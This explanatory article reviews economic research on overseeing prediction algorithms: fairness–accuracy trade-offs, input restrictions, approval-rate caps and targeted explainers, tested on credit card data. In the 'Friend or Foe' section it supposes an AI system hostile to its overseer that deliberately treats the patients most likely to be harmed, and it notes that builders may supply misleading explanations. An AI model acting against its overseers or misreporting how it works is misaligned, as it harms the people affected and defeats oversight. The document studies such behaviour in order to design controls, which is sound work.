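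An overseer that claims a better model exists therefore has to specify what the model should be accurate about. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) finds from the hospital data that the hospital could have reduced the disparity without making less accurate choices. The main analysis measures accuracy by patients' health. A builder that cares about cost could object to this measure, and the paper includes a variant that measures accuracy by cost instead.

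### When withholding a feature helps

Even when the builder and overseer agree on the outcome, they can disagree about how errors should fall across groups. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) study an overseer that controls the inputs and a builder that chooses the algorithm. The builder wants as few errors as possible. The overseer wants few errors in each group, but may also want a small gap between the groups' error rates.

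In the main example, half the people in each of two groups, red and blue, have a condition, and the builder has to decide who has the condition. Without a test, the builder is wrong half the time in both groups. Using a new test cuts the error rate to 0% for red patients and 40% for blue patients. Both groups are better off, but the gap between their error rates grows from zero to 40 percentage points.

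Whether to ban the test depends on how much the overseer dislikes the gap. Let its loss be

red error + blue error + k × gap

A ban gives a loss of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Allowing the test gives 0 + 0.4 + 0.4k. The ban is better only if k is above 1.5, so the overseer must care about a point of inequality more than 1.5 times as much as a point of error in either group, and must accept worse diagnoses for both groups. If the overseer chose the algorithm, it would not need to ban the test, because it could decide how to use the results. It benefits from a ban only because the builder uses whatever it learns to reduce total errors.

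The overseer can do better still if it knows which group each patient belongs to. It can pass on the blue patients' results unchanged and garble the red patients' results so that they too are right only 60% of the time. The builder then makes errors on 40% of each group, for a loss of 0.8. This beats the ban for every value of k. It also beats releasing the full results if k is above 1, but full release is better if k is below 1.

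Liang and colleagues prove that when an overseer with these kinds of aims is allowed to use group identity to decide what the builder sees, it should never completely ban a feature that could change the right decision for someone in each group. Some way of releasing part of the feature's information always serves the overseer better. The result assumes that the best algorithm for either group would still be worth using for a builder that cares about total errors. Releasing the feature in full can still be worse than a ban, because the builder may use it in ways the overseer dislikes.

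A ban on group identity itself can also hurt both groups. Suppose 70% of high-income borrowers who move often are creditworthy, because they move for better jobs, but only 30% of those who stay put are. Among low-income borrowers, who often move because of evictions, the figures are reversed. A lender that sees only how often people move can approve the movers and be wrong about 30% of the high-income group and 70% of the low-income group, or approve those who stay put, which reverses these error rates. A lender that also knows borrowers' income can keep its error rate to 30% in each group.

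Liang and colleagues call inputs like these *group-balanced*, meaning that each group has the lower error rate under the algorithm that is best for it. With *group-skewed* inputs, such as the medical test, one group has the lower error rate even under the algorithm that is best for the other. In the published version, Liang and colleagues (2026) conclude that making predictions worse for both groups to narrow the gap is justified only if the inputs are skewed. If they aren't, banning group identity or another informative input is a mistake for every overseer in the model.

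Liang and colleagues used the hospital data, which are skewed, to predict which patients would develop more than six chronic conditions. Even the algorithm that was best for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of them, compared with 1.9% of White patients. The one that was best for White patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. Since almost the same algorithm suited both groups, an overseer could narrow the gap mainly by accepting more errors for everyone. In a second dataset of 101,766 diabetes patient records, the error rates for men and women were both about 39%, and fairness and accuracy hardly conflicted.

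Controlling inputs also has a limit, because the builder can always ignore them. In the hospital data, predicting that nobody will become that ill is wrong for about 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients. Among the linear algorithms that Liang and colleagues examined, the one with the smallest gap in error rates between the two groups made more total errors than this, so no restriction on inputs could get a builder that cares only about total errors to choose it. In the diabetes data, however, restricting inputs was enough to achieve any overseer's preferred outcome.

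Overseers sometimes blur inputs instead of banning them. In 1997, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, grouped applicants' law-school test scores into broad ranges before passing them to the admissions committee. Adding more noise to one group's data than to another's is much more contentious, because it treats otherwise identical people differently based on their group, even if the builder's algorithm never sees the group. US law already forbids lenders to base decisions explicitly on race or sex. Where the law rules out group-specific treatment, banning an input outright can again be the best option for some overseers. Liang and colleagues suggest that some universities may now have a reason to drop test scores, because the Supreme Court has barred them from considering race.

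To use any of this, the overseer has to estimate the error rates, but it often sees outcomes only for the people an earlier system selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops statistical methods for this case, including a test of whether making predictions worse for both groups could ever be justified. An overseer that must set input rules before training may have to decide without this evidence.

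### Fixing approval rates when the system's aims are unknown

Liang and colleagues assume that the overseer knows what the builder wants. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) drop this assumption in *Friend or Foe*. Their overseer doesn't know whether an AI system shares the overseer's aims or works directly against them, and can't check the system's reasoning case by case. But the overseer can check how many people the system approves, much as employment and fair-lending regulators already monitor approval rates.

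In the main example, an AI system decides which patients to treat. A treatment that works is worth +1, one that fails −1, and no treatment 0. The overseer knows the average success rate in each group of patients, such as an age group, but not how the system's other inputs relate to success. The overseer fixes the share of each group that the system must treat, and the system picks the individuals. The overseer then considers two extremes, both of which assume the inputs predict success as well as they possibly could. In the best case, the system uses them to pick the patients most likely to benefit, and in the worst case, it picks those most likely to be harmed.

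Suppose a group has a 30% success rate and there are no restrictions on inputs. If the system has to treat 30% of the group, a friendly system picks exactly the people who will benefit, for a payoff of +0.3 per person in the group. A hostile one picks only people who won't benefit, for −0.3. Without a fixed rate, a hostile system could treat everyone who won't benefit, for −0.7. The overseer gets 0 for certain if it treats nobody.

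A lower rate reduces the risk and the benefit equally. Treating 15% gives +0.15 or −0.15. A rate above 30% makes both cases worse, since even a friendly system would run out of people to help. The choice then depends only on how much weight w the overseer puts on the worst case:

value = (1 − w) × best case + w × worst case

With +0.3 and −0.3, the value is positive only if w is below one half. A more cautious overseer should treat nobody, whatever rate it could set. Fudenberg and Liang show that the same one-for-one trade-off holds for any success rate when inputs are unrestricted. A cap on approvals limits the damage a system can do but doesn't improve the odds.

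Fudenberg and Liang prove that fixing approval rates is always at least as good as asking the system to report its predictions. If the overseer treated everyone whose reported chance of success was at least 50%, a hostile system could control how many people get the treatment as well as who gets it.

### Limiting what the inputs can reveal

The overseer can improve the odds by choosing inputs that are informative in only one direction. In the group with a 30% success rate, it could allow features that identify patients who are sure to benefit and remove features that identify patients who are especially unlikely to. Suppose the remaining inputs never put anyone's chance of success below 20%. At most 12.5% of the group can then be certain to benefit, because the other 87.5% have at least a 20% chance and the average must be 30%. If the overseer has the system treat 12.5% of the group, the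 payoff is +0.125 in the best case, where everyone treated is certain to benefit, and 0.125 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.075 in the worst case, where everyone treated has a 20% chance of success.

| Lowest chance of success the inputs can reveal | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Value if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no restriction) | 30% | +0.300 | −0.300 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 22.2% | +0.222 | −0.178 | −0.018 |
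| 20% | 12.5% | +0.125 | −0.075 | +0.005 |

An overseer that puts 60% of the weight on the worst case wouldn't use the system in the first two cases, but would gain a little from using it in the third.

Restricting the inputs in the other direction would be a mistake. If the overseer hid the strongest signs of success, so that nobody's chance appeared to be above 80%, treating 30% of the group would yield at most +0.18 and could still yield −0.3. In a group where most treatments fail, the sensible default is to treat nobody, so the system is useful only for finding the people who would benefit. Hiding signs of success removes evidence that a friendly system needs to find them, but it leaves a hostile system the evidence it needs of who won't benefit.

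The pattern is reversed for a group with a 70% success rate. The default is to treat everyone, for a payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the system is useful for finding the few patients to leave out. The overseer should give the system clear signs that a treatment will fail but limit its access to signs of success, since a hostile system would use signs of success to deny treatment to people who need it.

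In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) finds a similar asymmetry when a person makes the final decision. For example, a social worker who reads an algorithm's risk scores for reports of child maltreatment may know things about the family that the algorithm doesn't, but investigate too rarely because investigations are a burden to him. The best algorithm for the overseer may give as much information as possible about one kind of case and less than it could about the other. Xu also shows that insisting on the most accurate algorithm, or always leaving the final decision to a person, can make some decisions worse. Xu assumes that the overseer knows how the other party's aims differ from its own, whereas Fudenberg and Liang assume it doesn't.

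Overseers should trust an unknown system first in the groups where the default is least certain. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups. The last column below, derived from their formulas, gives the weight on the worst case at which the overseer should stop using the system, even with the best input limits.

| Age group | Success rate | Default | Stop using the system if w reaches |
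|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | Treat nobody | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | Treat everyone | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | Treat nobody | 0.56 |

In the youngest group, the average chance of benefiting is almost 50%. The overseer can therefore choose inputs under which even the patients least likely to benefit have a fairly good chance, which limits the damage a hostile system can do. In the oldest group, the average chance is 10%, so some patients must have a chance of 10% or less, and a hostile system can choose to treat them.

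These rankings assume that a failed treatment does as much harm as a successful one does good. In the earlier loan example, a default costs much more than a repaid loan earns, so the break-even chance of repayment is 83%. Fudenberg and Liang extend the main results to unequal payoffs like these, but leave out groups whose success rate is between 50% and the break-even point. In the loan example, that would exclude groups of applicants with repayment rates between 50% and 83%, which include many of the borderline cases.

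Fudenberg and Liang consider only complete agreement or complete hostility between builder and overseer, and leave partial disagreement to future work. Their worst case is also probably far too pessimistic for an ordinary commercial builder. A lender that cares too little about recessions still wants its customers to repay, and wouldn't deliberately pick those who will default. An overseer that relied on the worst case for such a lender would give up useful predictions.

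The input limits are the hardest part to put into practice. Fudenberg and Liang let the overseer choose any limits, without saying which features would produce them. To guarantee that nobody's chance of success appears below 20%, the overseer has to know what every combination of the permitted inputs could reveal. That may be feasible for a few blood tests with a long record of use. If the inputs include scans or doctors' notes, the system may find patterns that the overseer doesn't know about, and the guarantee would fail.

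## Judging a complex model by a simple description

Input limits and full disclosure are hard to apply to a credit score built from hundreds of features. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, describes the limited explainability of complex models as a significant challenge for regulators as well as banks.

The overseer can also let the builder use any inputs and any kind of model, and set requirements only for a simple description of the finished model. Blattner and colleagues work out how much control this gives the overseer, and when the overseer should ban complex models instead.

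### What the overseer sees

In their theory, the overseer sees an *explainer*, which is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen features. With a single yes-or-no feature, the regression amounts to two average scores, one for people who have the feature and one for people who don't. The overseer chooses the features and sets the numbers the regression must produce. The builder can then deliver any of the many prediction functions that produce those numbers.

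The builder wants to minimise the average squared error of its predictions, and it can choose very complicated functions as well as linear ones. The overseer knows the data but not the whole function, which may be too complex to understand or may be a trade secret.

Real explainers take other forms too. SHAP, a widely used tool, divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it, and other tools rank features by importance. *Explanations with a Purpose* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2023) also counts the scores on a limited number of test cases as an explainer, but its main results are for linear regressions.

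### How the builder responds

A regression splits any prediction function into two parts. The *linear part* consists of the fitted values from the regression on the chosen features. The *remainder* is everything else, and it is uncorrelated with those features. As a result, the average squared distance between the delivered function f and the function the builder would ideally like also splits in two:

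E[(f − builder's ideal)²] = E[(difference in linear parts)²] + E[(difference in remainders)²]

The overseer has fixed the linear part of f, so the builder can't change the first term. It can make the second term zero by keeping its preferred remainder. It therefore delivers

f = linear part required by the overseer + builder's preferred remainder

The builder can't change the linear part and gains nothing by distorting the remainder to compensate. Spiess's researcher chose the most precise unbiased estimator for the same reason.

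If the two parties care about the same population, the overseer's loss splits in the same way, so the overseer should require the linear part that its own ideal function would have. It can work out that part without knowing what the builder wants. It also doesn't have to build its ideal function, because regressing actual outcomes on the chosen features gives the same coefficients, on average, as regressing the best possible predictions of those outcomes. If the explainer has one yes-or-no feature, a regulator worried about recessions needs only two repayment rates from a recession, one for similar applicants with the feature and one for those without it.

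### An example with two features

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the theory with a lender that uses two facts about each applicant. A version with numbers might use a clean repayment record (x₁) and a home-equity credit line (x₂), which lets people borrow against the value of their house when they need to. Half of all applicants have a clean record, 30% have a credit line, and the two are unrelated. In ordinary years, people with credit lines are more likely to repay than others, but in a recession they are less likely to. The lender cares about the average over both, and the regulator cares only about recessions. Their ideal scores are

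score = 0.75 + 0.2(x₁ − 0.5) + w(x₂ − 0.3) + 0.1(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.3)

where w is +0.1 for the lender and −0.1 for the regulator. The last term, the *interaction*, lets the effect of a credit line depend on the applicant's record.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Lender's ideal score | Regulator's ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, credit line | 15% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Clean record, no credit line | 35% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
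| Poor record, credit line | 15% | 68.5% | 54.5% |
| Poor record, no credit line | 35% | 63.5% | 69.5% |

If the regulator sets no rules, the lender's scores are 14 points too high for people with credit lines and 6 points too low for everyone else. The regulator's loss is 0.3 × 0.14² + 0.7 × 0.06² = 0.0084.

Suppose the regulator asks for the average score of people with clean records and the average score of people with poor records. The lender's ideal function and the regulator's both give 85% and 65%, because their disagreement over credit lines cancels out within each group. The lender already meets the requirement, so it changes nothing and the loss is still 0.0084.

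Suppose the regulator asks about credit lines instead. The lender would like average scores of 82% for people who have one and 72% for people who don't, but the regulator requires 68% and 78%. The lender's best way to comply is to lower every score in the first group by 14 points and raise every score in the second by 6. The resulting scores are exactly the regulator's ideal ones, even though the regulator has seen only two averages.

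The regulator could also ban complex models and let the lender use only the repayment record. The regulator can then see the whole model and dictate every score, but everybody with a clean record gets 85% and everybody else gets 65%. The regulator's loss is 0.0026.

| Rule | Regulator's loss | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.0084 | 0 |
| Complex model, explainer on repayment record | 0.0084 | 0 |
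| Simple model using only repayment record | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| Complex model, explainer on credit line | 0 | 0.0084 |

The regulator does better by banning complex models than by allowing them and asking the wrong question about them, but asking the right question is better still. The lender prefers the ban to being asked the right question. Blattner and colleagues' theorem about when to allow complex models compares only the overseer's losses, so it doesn't show that the builder gains too. In their credit card data, however, both sides did better with a complex model and an explainer than with a simple model.

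### When the parties care about different people

The home-equity example is *model shift* because the two parties have different ideal functions for the same population. Under *covariate shift*, the parties have the same ideal function but care about different populations, as with the vendor of a screening tool and the hospital that buys it.

Covariate shift does no harm if the builder can use a flexible enough model. The vendor can then set the score for each type of patient separately, without accepting errors on one type to reduce errors on another, so the number of patients of each type makes no difference. The vendor gives every type a score equal to its true risk, which is also what the hospital wants.

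A simple model can create a disagreement where there was none. Suppose a patient's risk of a disease is 10%, plus 10 points for high blood pressure and 20 points for a heart condition. A flexible tool would give the four types of patient scores of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and both parties would be satisfied. If the tool can use only blood pressure, the best score for patients with high blood pressure depends on how many of them also have a heart condition:

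best score = 20% + 20% × (share with a heart condition)

If the share is 10% in the vendor's sample and 50% at the hospital, the vendor wants a score of 22% and the hospital wants 30%. Blattner and colleagues conclude that, in this case, allowing a flexible model is better for both parties than any restriction that affects the scores. The explainer doesn't matter because there is nothing to correct. *Explanations with a Purpose* states the result for loss functions in general, so it doesn't depend on squared errors.

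The vendor's population must, however, include every type of patient the hospital treats. A vendor that cares only about adults has no reason to get children's scores right. The theorem also does not account for limited data. If the vendor's sample contains only a few elderly patients, its risk estimates for them will be poor even if it can use any function. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would then see most of the errors and might reasonably ask the vendor to give older patients more weight or collect more data on them.

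### How a dislike of group differences becomes model shift

Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator that dislikes differences between groups still has an ideal score for each applicant, even though its complaint is about averages and not about any particular applicant.

Suppose the regulator's loss is the mean squared error plus λ times the gap in average scores between a majority and a minority. Let g(x) be the share of people with features x who belong to the majority, and ḡ the majority's share of the whole population. The gap can be written as an average over everybody:

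gap = E[f(x) × (g(x) − ḡ) / (ḡ(1 − ḡ))]

Raising the score for features x widens the gap if the majority is overrepresented among people with those features, and narrows it if the majority is underrepresented. At each x, the regulator weighs this effect against the squared error from moving away from the best prediction. Setting the derivative to zero gives

regulator's ideal score = best prediction − λ/(2ḡ(1 − ḡ)) × (g(x) − ḡ)

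For example, suppose the majority is 80% of the population and λ is 0.032. The factor in front of the bracket is then 0.032/0.32 = 0.1. The regulator wants a score 1 point below the best prediction if 90% of the people with an applicant's features belong to the majority, and 5 points above it if only 30% do. The adjustment uses only the features in x, so the model itself doesn't have to use anyone's group membership.

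The formula follows from a penalty proportional to the gap. Under this penalty, the regulator still gains from raising minority scores after the gap has closed, so a regulator with a large λ would want to reverse the gap. Blattner and colleagues chose this penalty because it simplifies the mathematics. They note that it is equivalent to a cap on the gap, which may be a more natural way for a regulator to express the same concern.

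### When to allow a complex model

With a complex model and an explainer, the overseer corrects whatever part of the disagreement the explainer can capture and suffers the rest. With a simple model, it dictates the whole function but loses whatever part of its own ideal function a simple model can't express. Under model shift, it should therefore allow the complex model if

unexplained part of (builder's ideal − overseer's ideal) < unexplained part of overseer's ideal

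where the unexplained part is the mean squared error left over after the best linear regression on the features in question. The explainer and the simple model can use different features. Put simply, the disagreement has to be easier to summarise than the overseer's ideal function.

In the home-equity example, the left side is zero if the explainer uses the credit line. The right side is 0.0026, because the best one-feature model uses the repayment record and leaves out both the regulator's view of credit lines and the interaction.

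The condition compares the absolute sizes of the leftovers, so a small disagreement can meet it even if the explainer captures none of it. Suppose the lender ignored credit lines apart from the interaction, so that its weight on them was zero instead of +0.1. An explainer on the repayment record would capture none of this disagreement, but the regulator's loss would be 0.0021, still slightly lower than with the simple model. The lender's function would be wrong about credit lines, but it would include the interaction, which the simple model leaves out.

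The same point applies to group differences. The disagreement there is the adjustment in the formula for the regulator's ideal score, so the left side becomes

[λ/(2ḡ(1 − ḡ))]² × (unexplained part of group membership)

(The paper's printed version leaves out the square.) With the numbers above, the factor is 0.01, and the variance of g(x) is at most 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so even an explainer that gave no information about group membership would leave a loss of at most 0.0016. The regulator would need a much larger λ to make a simple model worth considering, unless such a model could express the regulator's ideal function almost perfectly.

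A regulator should prefer a simple model when its disagreement with the lender is large and too complex for the explainer to capture. Suppose the lender's weight on the interaction was −0.3 and the regulator's was +0.1. The lender would then treat a credit line as a very good sign for people with poor records and a slightly bad one for everyone else. An explainer on the credit line would fix the average effect but miss this pattern, leaving a loss of 0.0084, which is more than the regulator would lose with the simple model. The regulator could avoid the ban on complex models by adding the combination of the two features to the explainer, but only if it knew to look for that combination.

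These results resemble the older theory of delegation. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list on the subject, Holmström showed that an overseer should give a better-informed party more freedom the more closely their preferences agree. For prediction algorithms, that freedom is permission to use a complicated function.

### What simple models cost in practice

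*Improving Explanations* (2026) summarises a disagreement among researchers about how much accuracy simple models lose. Some argue that simplicity reduces accuracy, while others argue that the trade-off rarely shows up in practice and that transparent models should be the default.

How much accuracy a simple model loses seems to depend on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several methods using macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942. A regulator that banned complex models would have given up very little on the first dataset and about half the score on the second.

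Some models fall between the two extremes. On the second dataset, ordinary decision trees scored 0.844, and the interpretable neural network that *XNNTab* introduces scored 0.878. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Given a random positive case and a random negative one, the black box ranked them correctly 91.7% of the time and the additive model 90.0% of the time. Blattner and colleagues' theorem covers only a linear model on a few features or no restriction. An overseer that can understand additive models or decision trees has a better alternative to complex models than the theorem assumes, though it may find a tree with thousands of branches no easier to follow than a neural network.

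These comparisons also measure how well a model predicts the recorded outcome. But the right side of the condition depends on how well a simple model can express the *overseer's* ideal function, which may be more or less complicated. For example, a five-feature model that predicts ordinary defaults well may poorly predict who will default in a recession.

### Choosing which features to ask about

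The overseer should choose the features that best explain its disagreement with the builder, because it is harmed only by the part left unexplained. Blattner and colleagues call a description that uses these features a *targeted explainer*. An *agnostic explainer* instead uses the features that best explain the builder's function as a whole, as many general-purpose tools are designed to do.

In the home-equity example, the repayment record accounts for 79% of the variation in the lender's ideal scores and the credit line for only 17%. A tool that describes a model by its most important feature would use the repayment record. That description would be accurate and fairly complete, but useless to the regulator, because the regulator and the lender agree about the repayment record.

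Suppose a manager uses a model to score job applicants on their education and gaps in their employment history, and the company worries about differences between men and women. If education explains most of the variation in scores, an agnostic explainer, which describes whatever best explains the scores overall, will describe how the model uses degrees. But if women are more likely to have employment gaps, the company should ask how the model uses those gaps.

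For group differences in general, the targeted explainer consists of the features that best predict group membership, whether or not they predict the outcome well. The regulator can find them by regressing group membership on the available features, without looking at the builder's model. If group membership is available, the explainer can be even simpler. An earlier result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues shows that the regulator should then fix the average score of each group and leave the rest of the function alone.

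If the disagreement is a linear function of the features in the explainer, the overseer gets exactly its ideal function, as it did with the credit line. Otherwise, the function still follows the builder's preferences on the part of the disagreement that the explainer misses. Adding features can only shrink this part, so under these assumptions the overseer should include as many as it can handle. But the extra features may also improve a simple model, so a longer explainer doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for a complex one.

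*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it helps someone make a decision. In one of its examples, an auditor has to tell whether a language model was trained on toxic or non-toxic comments. An explanation is useful here if it helps the auditor tell the two apart, even if it leaves out most of what the model does.

Explanation tools are usually compared in a different way. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns the explanations back into predictions and measures their accuracy. Predictions rebuilt from SHAP explanations ranked cases correctly 89.5% of the time, almost as often as the additive model. This suggests that SHAP preserves most of the black box's information about the outcome. But a regulator in the home-equity example could get an equally good result from an explainer based on the repayment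 record and still learn nothing about the disagreement. A better test for an overseer would be whether the explanation distinguishes the model the builder wants from the one the overseer wants.

### If the overseer knows less than the theory assumes

Blattner and colleagues assume that the overseer knows the distribution of the data, which lets it calculate the right requirement. In practice, a regulator may have little data on recessions, or the next recession may differ from the last one. An explainer still helps as long as the overseer's error in setting the requirement is smaller than the disagreement it corrects. In the home-equity example, the lender's weight on the credit line is 0.2 above what the regulator wants. If the regulator required a weight of −0.2 when −0.1 was right, its loss would be 0.0021, a quarter of the loss without any rule. If it required −0.3, its loss would be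 0.0084, the same as without any rule.

A less certain overseer might do better to allow a range of values than to require a single one. The builder could then use what it knows about the data to choose within that range, much as the lender in the earlier example could choose any credit limit below the cap. Blattner and colleagues allow for such ranges in their general setup, but they solve it only for an overseer that knows the distribution.

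The 2023 version of Blattner and colleagues' paper shows that an overseer that has to choose the explainer's features before it knows the details should pick those it expects to leave the least disagreement unexplained. Suppose the regulator can ask about one feature and thinks there is a 70% chance that the parties will disagree about credit lines and a 30% chance that they will disagree about repayment records, by 0.2 in either case. If it asks about credit lines, it misses a disagreement about repayment records, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. If it asks about repayment records, it misses a disagreement about credit lines, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.0084 = 0.0059. So the regulator should announce that it will ask about credit lines, and set the required averages once it has the data.

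An overseer can calculate its requirement without knowing the builder's aims. Choosing which features to put in the explainer is harder, because the overseer has to know what the two disagree about. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticizes classic delegation models for assuming that the other party's bias is known, which it considers unrealistic for AI systems. It treats both the system's aims and its abilities as uncertain, and examines when delegating a decision is still sensible.

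This objection is more serious in some applications than in others. Everyone knows that lenders want profit, and fair-lending regulators usually know which groups they are worried about. But someone who buys a general-purpose AI system may have little idea how its choices will differ from their own. They would then have to use a limited explainer to check for many possible disagreements, and might miss the important one.

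Past decisions can offer some clues. In Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), certain error patterns would trigger further disclosure. If a screening tool is much less accurate for one group, the overseer could target the features that distinguish that group. But these clues can be misleading. When a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, even a lender with the same aims as the regulator will refuse many people who would have repaid. An overseer should therefore compare the errors with those it would expect from a builder that shared its aims.

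### Scores and decisions

The assumption of squared errors matters because it counts an error of 14 points equally wherever it occurs, while a lender that only approves or refuses loans cares about scores near its cut-off. With the 83% cut-off from the earlier loan example, the lender would approve only people with a clean record and a credit line, and the regulator would approve only people with a clean record and no credit line. Yet half of the regulator's loss of 0.0084 comes from the scores of people with a poor record, whom neither would approve.

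Squared errors also explain why the builder leaves the remainder alone. A lender that cared only about its profit from approved loans would have no such reason, and in the example it could meet the requirement on credit lines without changing any approvals. The regulator would have to set requirements for approvals instead, such as approving nobody with a credit line and half of everyone else. The lender would then choose the half with clean records, which is what the regulator wants. Blattner and colleagues expect their results to carry over to yes-or-no decisions, with the loss from simplicity depending on the cases near the cut-off, but they don't prove it. Scores may still matter because lenders also use them to set interest rates and credit limits.

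The choice of penalty for group differences also affects the explainer. If the penalty grew with the square of the gap between groups, the regulator might do better with features related to both group membership and the outcome. Some laws also apply to how a builder arrived at its model, including the data and the training procedure. A description of the finished function doesn't cover these, so Blattner and colleagues accept that an overseer may sometimes have to examine the whole process.

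Finally, the theory assumes that the explainer is honest. Builders can make summaries misleading, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) warns, so an overseer should calculate its own summary or require proof that the builder's is accurate.

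## The test on credit card lending

Blattner and colleagues applied their theory to US credit card data. They built the scoring models that a lender would choose under different rules, then measured how well each model served the lender and the regulator. No actual lender or regulator took part.

### Data and method

The main data are about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The outcome to predict is default on the card within 24 months, and about 15% of the people defaulted. Each file has 518 features, such as past defaults, balances, credit limits, and flags for missing or extreme values. Blattner and colleagues trained the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest.

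The lender's complex model uses boosted trees and all 518 features. A simple model is a linear regression on five features, and the explainer also uses five. There are about 300 billion ways to choose five features from 518, too many to try, so Blattner and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression whose penalty on coefficient size sets many coefficients to zero. They adjusted the penalty until five features remained. For the agnostic explainer, LASSO selected features that predict repayment, and for the targeted explainer, features that predict where the lender and the regulator disagree.

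To find the lender's response to an explainer, they trained the model that each side would prefer, then replaced the linear part of the lender's scores with the linear part of the regulator's. The exercise assumes that the lender responds this way, as the theory predicts, and measures how much each rule would help or hurt the two sides with real credit files.

### The two regulators

One regulator dislikes group differences, so its loss includes a penalty of λ times the gap in average scores. Blattner and colleagues set λ high enough that the scores in the regulator's preferred complex model are uncorrelated with minority status. In the theory, moving from the lender's ideal function to the regulator's raises the error by half of λ times the fall in the gap. Here the error rose by 0.0143 and the gap fell by 0.0921, which implies that λ is about 0.31.

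The files don't record race, so Blattner and colleagues estimated it. They used a model trained on Florida voter records to predict each person's race or ethnicity from the spelling of their name. They then updated the prediction using the racial make-up of the census blocks where the person lived in 2000 and 2010, and assigned the most probable category. They combined all minorities into one group, which makes up 19.7% of the sample. The scoring models never use this group label. The method is more likely to misclassify minority people as non-minority if they live in mostly non-minority areas, and these people tend to have higher incomes and more education. Blattner and colleagues doubt that this affects their conclusions, but the true gaps could be somewhat larger or smaller than the measured ones.

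The other regulator cares only about recessions, while the lender gives them a weight of 20%. To represent a recession, Blattner and colleagues added the files of 50,000 people whose recent credit card applications had been rejected. They assumed that all of these people would default in a recession and that none would otherwise. The lender's ideal score for someone in this group is therefore 80% and the regulator's is zero, while the two agree about everyone else. The targeted explainer uses the features that best predict who belongs to the rejected group.

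### Results on group differences

The table shows the approval gap if the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The last column is the error plus 0.31 times the score gap. For comparison, giving everyone the same average score would produce an error of about 0.130.

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Score gap (points) | Prediction error | Regulator's loss |
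|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no rule | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 | 0.125 |
| Lender's complex model, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 | 0.117 |
| Lender's complex model, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 | 0.115 |
| Lender's own simple model | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 | 0.130 |
| Regulator's simple model | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 | 0.125 |
| Regulator's preferred complex model | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 | 0.111 |

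Both explainers remove most of the approval gap, and so does the regulator's simple model. The results table shows that a gap of 1.0 point remains with the simple model, though the paper's introduction describes that figure as the reduction. The test set contains roughly 12,000 minority applicants, so each approval gap has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The difference between 0.9 and 1.0 is well within that margin, but the fall from 4.5 is far too large to be chance.

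The targeted explainer beats the regulator's simple model on approvals and accuracy, but leaves a slightly larger gap in average scores. An earlier version of the experiment, which Blattner and colleagues presented in November 2021, showed a clearer trade-off. It used a neural network with 50 features and measured the gap in log odds. The gap was 0.331 for the simple model, compared with 0.457 for the complex model with a targeted explainer. However, the complex model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 82.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the simple model.

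In the 2024 version, the regulator's loss is about the same with its own simple model as with no rule, because the simple model narrows the gap but predicts much worse. The targeted explainer clearly reduces the regulator's loss, and the lender also predicts better than it could with either simple model.

Blattner and colleagues describe the loss of predictive power from the explainers as small, which seems to understate it. The lender's 518-feature model explains 28% of the variation in repayment without a rule, but only 21% with the targeted explainer, the same as a commercial credit score used on its own.

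The simple models do badly mainly because they have so few features. A linear model that uses all 518 features explains 26% of the variation, almost as much as the boosted trees, while the lender's five-feature model explains 15%. The results are evidence against limiting lenders to a handful of features, but much weaker evidence against requiring linear models. Blattner and colleagues found a similar pattern with ten and twenty features. But linear models with many overlapping features can be hard to read. In one of their regressions, with just eight features, two nearly identical flags have coefficients of about −89 and +89, which almost cancel out.

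### How much the choice of features mattered

The agnostic explainer deals mostly with missed payments and debt collections. The targeted explainer deals more with access to credit and how people use it, such as their average credit limit and whether they pay off their cards. In the lender's unrestricted model, people with higher limits tend to get lower predicted default rates. Under the regulator's requirement, they tend to get slightly higher ones.

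Even so, the agnostic explainer achieves about 87% of the targeted explainer's reduction in the regulator's loss. In the home-equity example, an explainer on the wrong feature achieved no reduction. The results differ because the information in real credit features overlaps. The share of a person's accounts that have ever been delinquent strongly predicts default, and it is also correlated with minority status (0.17), almost as strongly as the average credit limit is (−0.18). A regulator that asks about delinquency therefore also corrects some of the group difference.

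The targeted explainer might have done better if its features had been chosen by a method other than LASSO. Two of the five features LASSO selected are flags for a missing balance and a missing credit limit on the same kind of card. They carry almost the same information, so the regulator effectively had four features.

### Results on recessions

In the recession case, the lender's loss is 80% of its error in normal times plus 20% of its error in a recession. The regulator's loss is the recession error alone.

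| Model | Lender's loss | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no rule | 0.110 | 0.1778 |
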